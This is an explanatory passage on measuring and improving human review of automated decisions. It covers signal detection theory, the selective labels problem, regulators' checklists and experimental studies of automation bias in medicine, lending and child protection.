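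Overall accuracy is not a safe measure of how well someone reviews decisions. If the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, an employee who confirms everything without looking scores 98 per cent, while Ruth, who reads the files, scores 94. Ruth's score fairly measures her effect on outcomes, but the other employee's score does not show that he is a good reviewer. His accuracy always matches the software's, so it would fall if the software got worse.

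*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the field, reports that there is still limited consensus on how to measure whether people rely on AI appropriately. Many studies report how often people agree with the AI or switch to its answer, but not whether they were right to do so. Some measure how much people say they trust the system, which is even weaker evidence of appropriate reliance.

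### Telling errors apart and deciding when to act

Ruth might do better if she were more cautious and overrode only the most obvious errors. To work out how much that would help, we need to measure separately how well she can tell wrong outputs from right ones and how suspicious she has to be before she acts. Signal detection theory, which came out of statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, provides a way to do this.

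In the theory, each file gives Ruth a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but some right outputs look odd and some wrong ones look normal. Ruth overrides whenever the impression passes her threshold. If she lowers the threshold, she corrects more errors but also overturns more right outputs. If she raises it, she does less of both. To correct more errors without overturning more right outputs, she has to get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

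Psychologists call this ability sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), and calculate it as

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For Ruth, z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645, so her d′ is 1.645. Jan's d′ is zero because he is as likely to override a right output as a wrong one. Omar's d′ has no finite value because z(0%) does not exist. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction that adds half a case to each count and one case to each total, which gives Omar a d′ of about 4.9.

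The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the distinction matters with an example of two people who take a memory test for faces. The first recognises 84 per cent of the faces he has seen, but also wrongly "recognises" 16 per cent of the new ones. For the second, the figures are 98 and 50 per cent. The first person's overall accuracy is 84 per cent and the second's is 74 per cent, yet both have a d′ of 2, which means their memories are equally good. The second person is less accurate because he is too ready to say yes. A manager with two such reviewers might dismiss the less accurate one when that reviewer only needed different instructions.

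Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose applying signal detection theory to human oversight. They argue that oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, and that features of the task, the system and the person can affect either sensitivity or the threshold, which they call response bias. They apply the theory to unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones. For unfair outputs, an organisation has to choose a standard of fairness first, because without one nobody can tell whether an override was a correction or a false alarm.

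The theory also gives the best threshold for any reviewer. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, if all mistakes are equally serious, Ruth should override an output only when her impression is at least (1 − e)/e times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where e is the software's error rate. If the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, that ratio is 49. At this threshold, Ruth would make about two overrides in 1,000 cases, correcting about 6 per cent of errors and overturning fewer than one right output. The total number of errors would fall from 20 to about 19.5.

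With the better software, Ruth does best if she almost never overrides it. With the weaker software, the best threshold would reduce her final errors from 95 to about 84. But if a bank wants her to correct a substantial share of rare errors, it has to raise her sensitivity. Telling her to be more vigilant would only lower her threshold, whereas a reviewer with a d′ of 3 could reduce the 20 errors to about 11.

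*Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar result with a model of people who take advice from an AI. When the person and the AI are about equally accurate, the person does best with no general leaning for or against the advice. Leaning towards accepting it helps when the AI is more accurate but can hurt when the person is.

These figures assume that both groups of impressions form bell curves of equal width. The *Encyclopedia* notes that real data often depart from this, so the 6 per cent is an illustration. Ruth's threshold would probably also change. In the image-labelling experiments in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed more targets and raised fewer false alarms as targets became rarer. If Ruth reacted the same way to the better software, she would leave fewer than 59 errors but also catch fewer than ten. The software's design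 can also shift her threshold, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies reporting only accuracy and agreement cannot detect such a shift.

### Estimating the rates without an answer key

All of these calculations require knowing which outputs were wrong. A real bank doesn't know this, which is why it needs Ruth. It can still estimate h and f in several ways, though each misses something different.

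The most direct method is *blind re-review*. An expert decides a random sample of finished cases afresh, without seeing the software's output or Ruth's decision. The sample has to include cases Ruth left alone, because those contain the errors she missed. With the better software, Ruth overrides 59 of 1,000 outputs and confirms 941, of which ten are wrong. A 10 per cent sample would contain, on average, one of those ten. It is more efficient to re-review all the overrides, add as many confirmed cases as the bank can afford, and then weight the results to match the real proportions.

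The expert makes mistakes too, and they matter most when Ruth's errors are rare. If the expert wrongly disputes 3 per cent of the 931 outputs that Ruth rightly confirmed, she will report 28 nonexistent errors along with the ten real ones. A second expert should therefore review every disputed case before anyone counts it against Ruth.

*Planted cases* avoid this problem because whoever plants them knows the answer. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly adding mistakes to an AI's advice and recording whether people report them. The paper compares this to the fake scam emails companies use to test their employees. An investigator first picks a mistake that is significant but not too obvious, then assesses the risks. After the drill, she checks for harm and helps those who failed, starting with a simple warning.

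More realistic drills are less safe. An unannounced drill during normal work shows how people really behave, but a doctor who fails it may act on false medical advice. Hunter and colleagues suggest that managers avoid emergencies or let doctors suspend drills, and that in the most dangerous settings, such as nuclear command, drills should take place only in training. They also expect some people to overreact and start rejecting good advice. A drill could therefore raise both h and f and make decisions worse.

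A test of whether overrides improve decisions should mix planted errors with outputs that the investigator knows to be right. Planted errors alone measure only h, the share of errors a reviewer catches, so a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score. The *Encyclopedia* describes the same flaw in psychology experiments that test only one kind of item, and calls it surprisingly common. The planted errors should also be about as rare as errors in real work, since people catch more of them when they are frequent.

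With the better software and an h of 50 per cent, Ruth helps only if her false override rate is below about 1 per cent. To be 95 per cent confident that it is, a statistician would need to see her handle some 300 correct outputs without a single false override. Measuring h takes fewer cases but is still imprecise. If Ruth catches ten of 20 planted errors, her true correction rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

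Time stamps are easier to collect but less informative. If a file takes three minutes to read and the reviewer confirmed the output after six seconds, she cannot have found an error that was visible only in the file. But a slow confirmation doesn't show that she read the file, since she may have been doing something else.

*Appeals* reveal errors that nobody caught earlier. If an insurer refuses 1,000 people, 20 of them appeal and 15 win, at least 15 refusals were wrong, assuming the appeal decisions were right. The 75 per cent success rate cannot be assumed to apply to the other 980, because people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, and others may be too ill to appeal or may not know they can. People rarely appeal against a loan they should not have received, so appeals reveal very little about wrong approvals.

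*Random assignment* can measure the overall effect of review without estimating h or f. The bank randomly chooses which cases Ruth reviews, lets the software's output stand in the rest, and compares the results. For loans in the EU, the unreviewed cases could be solely automated decisions, subject to all the restrictions of Article 22. Alternatively, a person can decide every case but see the software's recommendation only in a randomly chosen subset. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) used this design with American judges.

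### Outcomes that nobody can see

Many American judges receive advice from a risk assessment tool, which estimates, for example, whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. It is hard to tell whether these judges' overrides improve decisions, because when a defendant is kept in jail, nobody learns whether he would have turned up for trial.

| Tool's advice | Judge's decision | Does the court learn how the defendant behaves on release? |
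|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Yes |
| Release | Detain (an override) | No |
| Detain | Release (an override) | Yes |
| Detain | Detain | No |

Overrides are hard to evaluate because the decision itself determines which outcomes appear in the data, which is known as the *selective labels* problem. If a judge overrides the tool to release a defendant who then fails to return to court, the mistake is visible, but nobody can tell when she has jailed someone who would have returned. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses bail to explain the problem and calls it pervasive well beyond criminal justice. Lenders, for instance, never find out whether the people they refused would have repaid.

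An analyst might estimate the missing outcomes by assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with the same record. Suppose 100 defendants have identical scores, and the judge detains 20 and releases 80, eight of whom miss court. At the same rate of 10 per cent, two of the 20 detainees would have missed court if released. But the judge may have detained them because of something the tool never recorded, such as a gang tattoo or a lack of remorse (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026, *Man and Machine*). The true number is higher than two if such signs help predict missed court dates, but it may not be if they are noise. The data alone are consistent with any number from zero to 20.

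*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) notes that every method for filling in the missing outcomes rests on assumptions nobody can verify. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that if the judge has private information, it is still possible to establish a range for some measures of performance. Getting a single figure requires assuming, in effect, that the recorded data capture everything relevant to both the judge's choice and the outcome, and that every type of defendant has some chance of release.

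The best partial solution compares strict and lenient judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe how Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied courts that assign cases to judges at random, so that both kinds of judge receive similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, of whom seven miss court, and a lenient judge releases 90, of whom 14 do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 defendants account for the extra seven failures. This suggests that 35 per cent of the defendants whom only the strict judge jails would miss court if released. The comparison can't show how the ten whom even the lenient judge jails would behave, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions for such defendants.

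In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) developed methods to evaluate overrides despite the missing outcomes. They found that 90 per cent of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it.

Even with complete data, people could disagree about what counts as an error. A sentencing judge who overrides a low risk score because she thinks the crime deserves punishment has not made a failed prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this the problem of omitted payoffs. The problem is smaller in the bail decisions that Kleinberg and colleagues examined, because the law required those judges to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest. Rearrest is a less reliable measure than missed court dates, because many crimes go unreported and police are more active in some places than others.

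### What two regulators want on record

Two regulators list what organisations should record about their reviewers. The European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a test of legal compliance. *Human review* is part of an audit toolkit that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office publishes for technical and compliance staff.

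| Evidence | EDPS checklist | ICO toolkit | Use in estimating the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Record and analyse all of them; track their frequency | Log each one with the reasons | Gives f only if someone also checks which overrides were right |
| Samples | Set a sampling rate, such as 10%, and include different outcomes | Document the method and size, target accuracy and tolerances | Can give e and h if the sample covers confirmed cases |
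| Planted cases | Inject anomalies regularly where this harms nobody; record accuracy and speed | Consider "mystery shopping" with misleading information | Gives h |
| Time | Measure average reaction time; cap workloads | Set a manageable caseload | Exposes reviews too fast to be real |
| Reviewers' own errors | Test staff without the system; record disagreements between them | Be able to re-review the work of a "rogue" reviewer; consider tools that find errors reviewers introduce | Helps to estimate f |

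The EDPS goes further on testing by including checks of how staff perform without the system. These checks also supply a baseline that reliance drills need, because Hunter and colleagues count people as over-reliant only if they follow advice on a problem they would have solved better alone. The ICO's "mystery shopping" involves giving misleading information to a reviewer who disagrees with the AI, which seems to test whether she will stand by a sound override as much as whether she can spot an error.

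The weak point in the EDPS's list is its choice of performance indicators. Its examples are error detection rate and override frequency, with no measure of false overrides. If Ruth's manager rewards her on both indicators and she lowers her threshold until she catches 75 per cent of the better software's errors, her override frequency triples. With the same sensitivity as before, she now overturns about 163 right outputs in every 1,000 cases, and the final errors rise from 59 to about 168. The EDPS also tells institutions to measure how oversight affects the quality of decisions, which would reveal this increase in errors, but it does not explain how to measure that effect.

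The ICO pays more attention to mistakes that reviewers introduce, but largely because those mistakes could feed back into the system and corrupt its later decisions. The ICO's targets for accuracy and error rates apply to the AI's outputs. An organisation would have to apply the same targets to the final decisions after review to find out whether its reviewers are helping.

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that checklists are efficient but may lead people to assume that oversight works. Testing real overseers would show whether they catch errors and override correctly, but it is expensive and requires expertise. They suggest starting with a checklist and testing where it gives no clear answer. This approach seems too lenient for systems with low error rates, where even a diligent, well-trained reviewer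 with plenty of time can do more harm than good.

A useful test can rely on simple records. Campagner and colleagues use four facts about each case: what the person thought before seeing the AI's output, what the AI concluded, what the person finally decided, and what the right answer was. Most organisations already store the AI's conclusion and the final decision. They could ask reviewers to record their initial judgement in a sample of cases, and pay for expert re-review to establish the right answer as far as possible.

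## Why reviewers miss the machine's errors

Ruth, the imaginary loan reviewer, corrected half of the software's errors. In the other half, she may have confirmed a refusal without opening the payslip that contradicted it, or she may have read the payslip, noticed the contradiction and confirmed the refusal anyway.

Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, give these failures separate names. *Weak* automation bias means following a system's output, or its silence, without consulting available contrary evidence. *Strong* automation bias means following the system even after attending to that evidence. "Weak" describes how little thought the person gives the case, not how little harm results. A screen that makes Ruth open the payslip might cure weak bias, but it would do nothing for strong bias, because she has already read the payslip.

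Both forms of automation bias presuppose that the reviewer could have known better. Jovchevski and colleagues count contrary evidence only if someone with the right expertise could recognise it as contrary by thinking about it properly. If an employer gives a reviewer more files than anyone could check, her mistakes result from the impossible workload, not from automation bias. That seems a fair way to assign blame, but it will be hard to apply in the many offices where the workload is neither reasonable nor plainly impossible.

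### From cockpits to mammograms

Psychologists who study why people miss a machine's errors began with pilots. Jovchevski and colleagues recount a 1992 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and others in which pilots facing a simulated engine fire received an instruction from an automated checklist to shut down the engine that was not burning. Three in four followed it, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the checklist. One in four pilots with a traditional checklist made the same mistake.

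Mosier, Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick took this further in flight simulations. In a 2000 paper, they attributed automation bias to people using the machine's cue as a shortcut to avoid searching for evidence. Participants who thought computers were better at making decisions made more errors by following wrong advice, but the link was weak. It had been strong in an earlier experiment, where the contrary information was easy to see. The researchers thought that when people have to look for the evidence, vigilance matters far more than beliefs about the computer. This resembles the distinction between weak and strong bias that Jovchevski and colleagues drew 25 years later.

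In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each to a category on BI-RADS, a standard scale for findings in breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a category, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

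| Radiologists' experience | Number of readers | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's suggestions were correct, novice radiologists were almost as accurate as veterans. The veterans did noticeably better only when the suggestions were wrong, and even then they got more than half of the cases wrong. Thomas Dratsch called this surprising in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the society that publishes the journal.

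The gap between 80 and 20 per cent overstates the harm from wrong advice, however, because it compares bad advice with good advice, which presumably raised accuracy. Nobody in the experiment read mammograms without suggestions, so we don't know how well the same radiologists would have done alone on those 12 images. The experiment also included only five very experienced readers.

Studies differ on how much experience helps. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, including some on which an AI had marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63.3 per cent of the scans with false marks unremarkable when they worked without the AI, but only 23.3 per cent when they saw the marks. For very experienced readers, the figure was 63.3 per cent both times. Yet Mosier's group found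 in 1998 that experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems that the automation had not flagged. Experience may help people dismiss a false alarm, which gives them something specific to check, more than it helps them notice a problem the machine has missed.

### Looking less

The most direct evidence that reviewers search less when the machine flags nothing comes from an eye-tracking study. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues recorded where ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme looked as they examined mammograms. The readers had a median of 14 years in the job. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, the test set had 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them and raised a false alarm in another 14.

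Without AI, the median reader found 71 per cent of the 14 cancers that the AI missed, or about ten. With AI, the figure fell to 39 per cent, or between five and six. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers also fixed their eyes on these cases less, and for a shorter time. This would be consistent with weak automation bias, in which readers searched less because the AI marked nothing, and so missed cancers they would otherwise have found. The eye movements do not prove that the reduced search came first, because a reader who had already decided that an image was normal would also stop looking.

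People cut short their search for information even when the task is easy. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment by Lyell and others in which 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated electronic system. In simple scenarios, wrong advice from the system raised errors of omission by 33.3 per cent and errors of commission by 65.8 per cent, compared with having no advice. This was partly because students consulted less of the information that could have shown that the advice was wrong.

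### Pulled towards the machine's number

A reviewer who does examine the evidence may still start from the machine's answer and adjust it too little. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in 20 tissue images were tumour cells, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen.

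In a statistical model of experts' final answers, an expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44. If a pathologist first judged that 20 per cent of the cells were cancerous and the AI said 40, she would settle at around 29. One kind of DNA test needs at least 25 per cent tumour cells to be reliable. If her first estimate was right, she would now wrongly judge the sample suitable for that test, even though she moved less than halfway towards the AI's figure.

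Moving part of the way towards a second opinion is often sensible, and the experts' estimates were closer to the truth on average when they had the AI. But at the 25 per cent threshold, which is the one that matters for the test, moving towards the AI's answer did slightly more harm than good. The experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI in 67 of 560 estimates, correcting a wrong answer in 29 cases and making a right answer wrong in 38.

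Rosbach and colleagues express the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent, in line with the 6 to 11 per cent that an earlier review found across medical specialties. They calculate this rate from all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the expert was wrong from the start. The rate must be higher among cases where the AI was wrong and the expert was initially right. A ten-second countdown did not make these reversals more frequent, but it raised the average error of the resulting estimates from 19.4 to 27.8 percentage points.

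The 38 reversals are weaker evidence of automation bias than Jovchevski and colleagues suggest. They treat the reversals as strong automation bias because the experts had formed a correct judgment and then deferred to the AI. But the experts had made their own estimates at least two weeks earlier and may not have remembered them. No group repeated the task without AI, so some of the reversals could be ordinary inconsistency in a task on which pathologists often disagree.

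### Trusting the machine and doubting oneself

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in 2010 that automation bias comes from overtrust, meaning more trust than a system's performance justifies. This is compatible with the explanation that people defer to save mental effort, but overtrust better explains why some people look at the evidence and still defer. Some of that trust exists before the system has done anything. In a 2002 study by Dzindolet and others, most participants expected an automated aid to outperform a human one by a wide margin.

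A trust game by Klingbeil and others (2024), which Jovchevski and colleagues also describe, comes closer to isolating strong bias. Each participant studied another player's past choices, judged whether that player would cooperate and then decided whether to cooperate too. Among those who thought the other player was very likely to refuse, only 6 per cent cooperated without advice. When they were advised to cooperate and the advice was labelled as coming from an AI, 44 per cent did. Advice labelled as an expert's had no significant effect. Many participants given the AI-labelled advice therefore acted against a judgment they had just formed from evidence.

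Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust in a system is appropriate when it matches what the system can do, however confident the person feels. Deferring may look sensible when Ruth is unsure about a file and the system is right more often than she is, but on their view her doubt is not enough to justify it. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy but is not confident. He knows that the scoring system has little data on gig workers, yet when it labels the applicant high-risk, he defers because it has generally served him well.

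The example is convincing because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case, but it does not show whether reviewers without such a reason trust the system too much. A reviewer who always defers to a system that is right 96 per cent of the time will be wrong in one case out of 25 without having reasoned badly, so a single wrong outcome cannot show that she trusted it too much. Her sensitivity (d′), which measures how well she distinguishes the system's correct decisions from its errors, would be better evidence.

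### Forty heart sounds

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a system with a good reputation starts to fail. They describe all 48 participants as physicians, but 37.5 per cent were final-year medical students. Another 40 per cent were residents, and only 23 per cent were experienced doctors.

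Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, using a visual display of the sound and an AI's answer. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation, but had edited its answers so that they became less accurate in steps. The answers were right in 90 per cent of the first ten cases, 60 per cent of the next ten, 50 per cent of the third ten and none of the last ten. In the last block, the display also came from a different recording than the sound, as an extra sign that something was badly wrong.

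Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they gave their own. The other half had to record a judgment and a confidence rating first, then saw the AI's answer and could change their minds. Requiring a judgment first is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes reviewers think for themselves. Based on earlier work, the researchers expected it to help people catch the AI's errors.

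Participants' average accuracy fell from 81.45 per cent in the first block to 58.33 per cent in the last. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, because only one of its ten answers was wrong. To score lower than that, participants must have overridden between 10 and 21 per cent of its correct answers, depending on how often they caught the wrong one. In the last block, every AI answer was wrong, so their accuracy of 58.33 per cent means they accepted about 42 per cent of its errors.

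Half of the participants recorded a judgment before seeing the AI's answer, which gives a baseline for how well people did on the same recordings without advice. The accuracy of these judgments did not change significantly across the four blocks, so the sounds had not become noticeably harder, and the mismatched display had not by itself ruined people's judgment. From the second block onwards, advised participants did better than the AI but worse than this baseline, so they would have made fewer mistakes without the advice.

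Judging first did not help. In the last block, people who recorded their own answer before seeing the AI's ended up 52.08 per cent correct, little better than chance, while those who saw the AI's answer first reached 64.58 per cent. The judge-first group finished below its own baseline, so its members must have changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. They did so moments after recording their own answers, which makes this better evidence of strong automation bias than the pathology study.

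The confidence ratings suggest why. In the judge-first group, confidence fell from block to block even before people saw the AI's answer, though their accuracy held steady. They seem to have taken the growing number of disagreements as a sign that they were getting worse. Schlicker and colleagues note that confidence fell sooner than trust in the AI, and tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent led people to question themselves instead of the machine. Overall, the two fell by almost the same amount on five-point scales, with confidence after seeing the AI's answer dropping from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03. Recording an answer first may also have made things worse by turning each disagreement into an open contradiction, but the experiment did not test that.

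Only six of the 48 people (12.5 per cent) mentioned afterwards, without being prompted, that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. A system that is wrong ten times in a row ought to be easier to catch than one whose accuracy slips from 96 to 90 per cent.

Some features of the experiment limit what hospitals can learn from it. Participants had no patient in front of them and no other test results, either of which could have exposed a wrong answer. The blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The mismatched display and the AI's total failure occurred together, so Schlicker and colleagues cannot separate their effects. Only 24 people provided the baseline, and nobody knows how the others would have done alone. The result on cognitive forcing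 comes from two groups of 24 working on one narrow task. That is enough to refute the idea that judging first always protects people, but not to show that it usually fails.

### When the label shapes the evidence

Reviewers might learn to distrust a bad system if they could see how its cases turned out. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave each doctor 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The doctor decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well, or equally badly, in both groups.

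In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70 per cent of patients given the drug recovered, compared with 20 per cent of those not given it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70 per cent recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Drug that works | Useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
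| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Correct effectiveness rating | 50 | 0 |
| Doctors' rating for "highly sensitive" patients | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Doctors' rating for "lowly sensitive" patients | 51 | 47.2 |

The doctors' own choices helped to hide the error. In the first experiment, a typical doctor treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the others. She would then see about 19 recoveries in the first group and 14 in the second, which would seem to confirm the labels, although the whole difference arose because she had treated more people in the first group. She also had only three untreated "highly sensitive" patients to compare with the treated ones. This is a version of the selective labels problem that arises with bail.

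This cannot fully explain what happened with the useless drug, because about 21 patients in each group recovered whatever the doctor did. Vinas and colleagues suggest that when people often give a treatment and patients often recover, the coincidences create an illusion of cause and effect. On average, a doctor saw about 16 "highly sensitive" patients recover after treatment, compared with eight "lowly sensitive" ones, and may have given too little weight to those who recovered without it.

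This behaviour falls between weak and strong bias. The doctors saw every outcome, but could recognise the contradiction only by keeping count across dozens of patients. Their deference was also more reasonable than it looks, because they knew nothing about the disease, nobody had told them whether the AI was experimental, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that some of this may have been sensible caution, but argue that the doctors' ratings of the drug should still have reflected the recoveries. Participants also reported their own profession through an online survey platform.

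The effect may have little to do with AI. An earlier version by the same group, which used ordinary internet users and didn't mention AI, produced the same pattern, and the new experiments had no comparison group with labels from a human. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Klingbeil's trust game suggests that the word "AI" does carry extra authority, but a cooperation game is a very different task from diagnosis.

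### Advice from language models

Large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, give advice in fluent prose, often with reasons. Sánchez considers it plausible that this makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested it directly. Randomised trials have, however, tested whether doctors catch a language model's mistakes.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial that ran in Pakistan from June to August 2025. According to Sánchez, it involved 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult a large language model's advice. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases, and this group reasoned less accurately than the other. The training evidently did not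 make the physicians immune to these errors. It may still have helped, but the trial could not test this because it had no untrained group for comparison.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians all received advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light signal, which the researchers derived from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors can apparently resist bad advice better if they are told which cases to doubt. But the ratings also came from language models, and the trial doesn't show what happens when those models are wrong too.

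Physicians may also make the opposite mistake and reject a machine's correct advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave physicians difficult written cases and let half of them use GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. Those with access scored 76 per cent and those without it scored 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that clashed with their first impression, and others may have asked the model poor questions. The trial did not determine which explanation was right.

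### Simulations and routine care

No patient's treatment depended on the answers in these experiments. The machines were also wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, in 30 per cent of the mammograms that followed Dratsch's warm-up set and in half of the heart sounds. Sánchez concludes that such studies show clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how often it misleads them in practice.

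The artificial test conditions could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is in practice. A doctor on a ward has the patient's history, other tests and colleagues to consult, and she cares about the outcome, so she may catch more errors. But *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* warns that readers may be more vigilant when a test set contains unusually many cancers, and so correct more errors than they would in ordinary screening. A radiologist who has seen an AI perform well for two years also has much more reason to relax than one who has watched it get ten images right.

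The best evidence from routine care favours AI. In a Swedish trial that Sánchez describes, the breast screening programme randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44 per cent less reading to do. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds, which would include those that readers had missed, were no more common with AI. Any automation bias among these radiologists was too small to cancel the benefits. The figures do not measure how many cancers they missed because the AI had not flagged them.

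The Epic Sepsis Model is a less encouraging case. Hundreds of American hospitals used it to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. The hospitals had been using it without recognising how poorly it performed. This resembles the heart-sound experiment on a much larger scale, but automation bias is not the obvious explanation, because even an attentive nurse who sees one alert at a time cannot calculate how many cases the system misses. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect such failures, using tools that track results across many patients.

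Legal claims may eventually provide evidence about individual decisions. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol about NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England. Sokol reports that it has received its first claims that identify the use of AI as a possible factor in a patient's care. He advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected a recommendation, and to give a reason other than that the system made it.

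## What the reviewer needs to see and know

A reviewer can only give her own reason for accepting or rejecting a recommendation if she has information to base it on. Ruth may have very little. Suppose her screen shows an applicant's income, debts and repayment history next to the score that the software calculated from them. The software weighs these figures the same way each time. If she disagrees with the score, she is only weighing the same figures differently, and probably less well. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites decades of research in which statistical models made better predictions than experts.

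Ruth is in a much better position if she learns something the software did not take into account. A phone call to the employer may reveal that the applicant started a better-paid job last month. Similarly, a doctor can examine the patient, and an insurance reviewer can ask for a scan that is missing from the claim.

Such facts can justify an override when a hunch is too weak to do so. If the software errs in 2 per cent of cases, Ruth needs evidence that is at least 49 times as likely to turn up when the output is wrong as when it is right. Her usual suspicions are only ten times as likely to arise when the output is wrong.

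Now suppose she phones the employers of 1,000 refused applicants, 20 of whom the software should have accepted. In ten of those 20 cases, she learns of a new job that makes the loan affordable. In two of the 980 correct refusals, she hears similar news that is misleading. Such news is about 245 times as likely when the refusal is wrong. Acting on it corrects ten errors and adds two, which reduces the total from 20 to 12. The source must be independent, however. If the employer's payroll system supplied the outdated income figure, asking the payroll office would only repeat the mistake.

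### Wrong scores at a child protection hotline

Some of the best field evidence that people can correct a machine in this way comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's hotline take calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator. In August 2016, the county gave them a risk assessment tool that predicts, for each child, whether the authorities will remove the child from home and whether someone will call about the child again. The worker sees the highest result for any child in the case, as a score from 1 to 20. If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to send an investigator.

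The county later discovered that a technical fault had made the tool's live database queries wrongly return zero for some inputs, so some of the scores shown to workers were incorrect. Most scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off. De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the displayed scores with recalculated ones to see which the workers' decisions followed. Their data covered 11,802 cases from January 2015 to December 2017 and left out calls that the law required the county to investigate.

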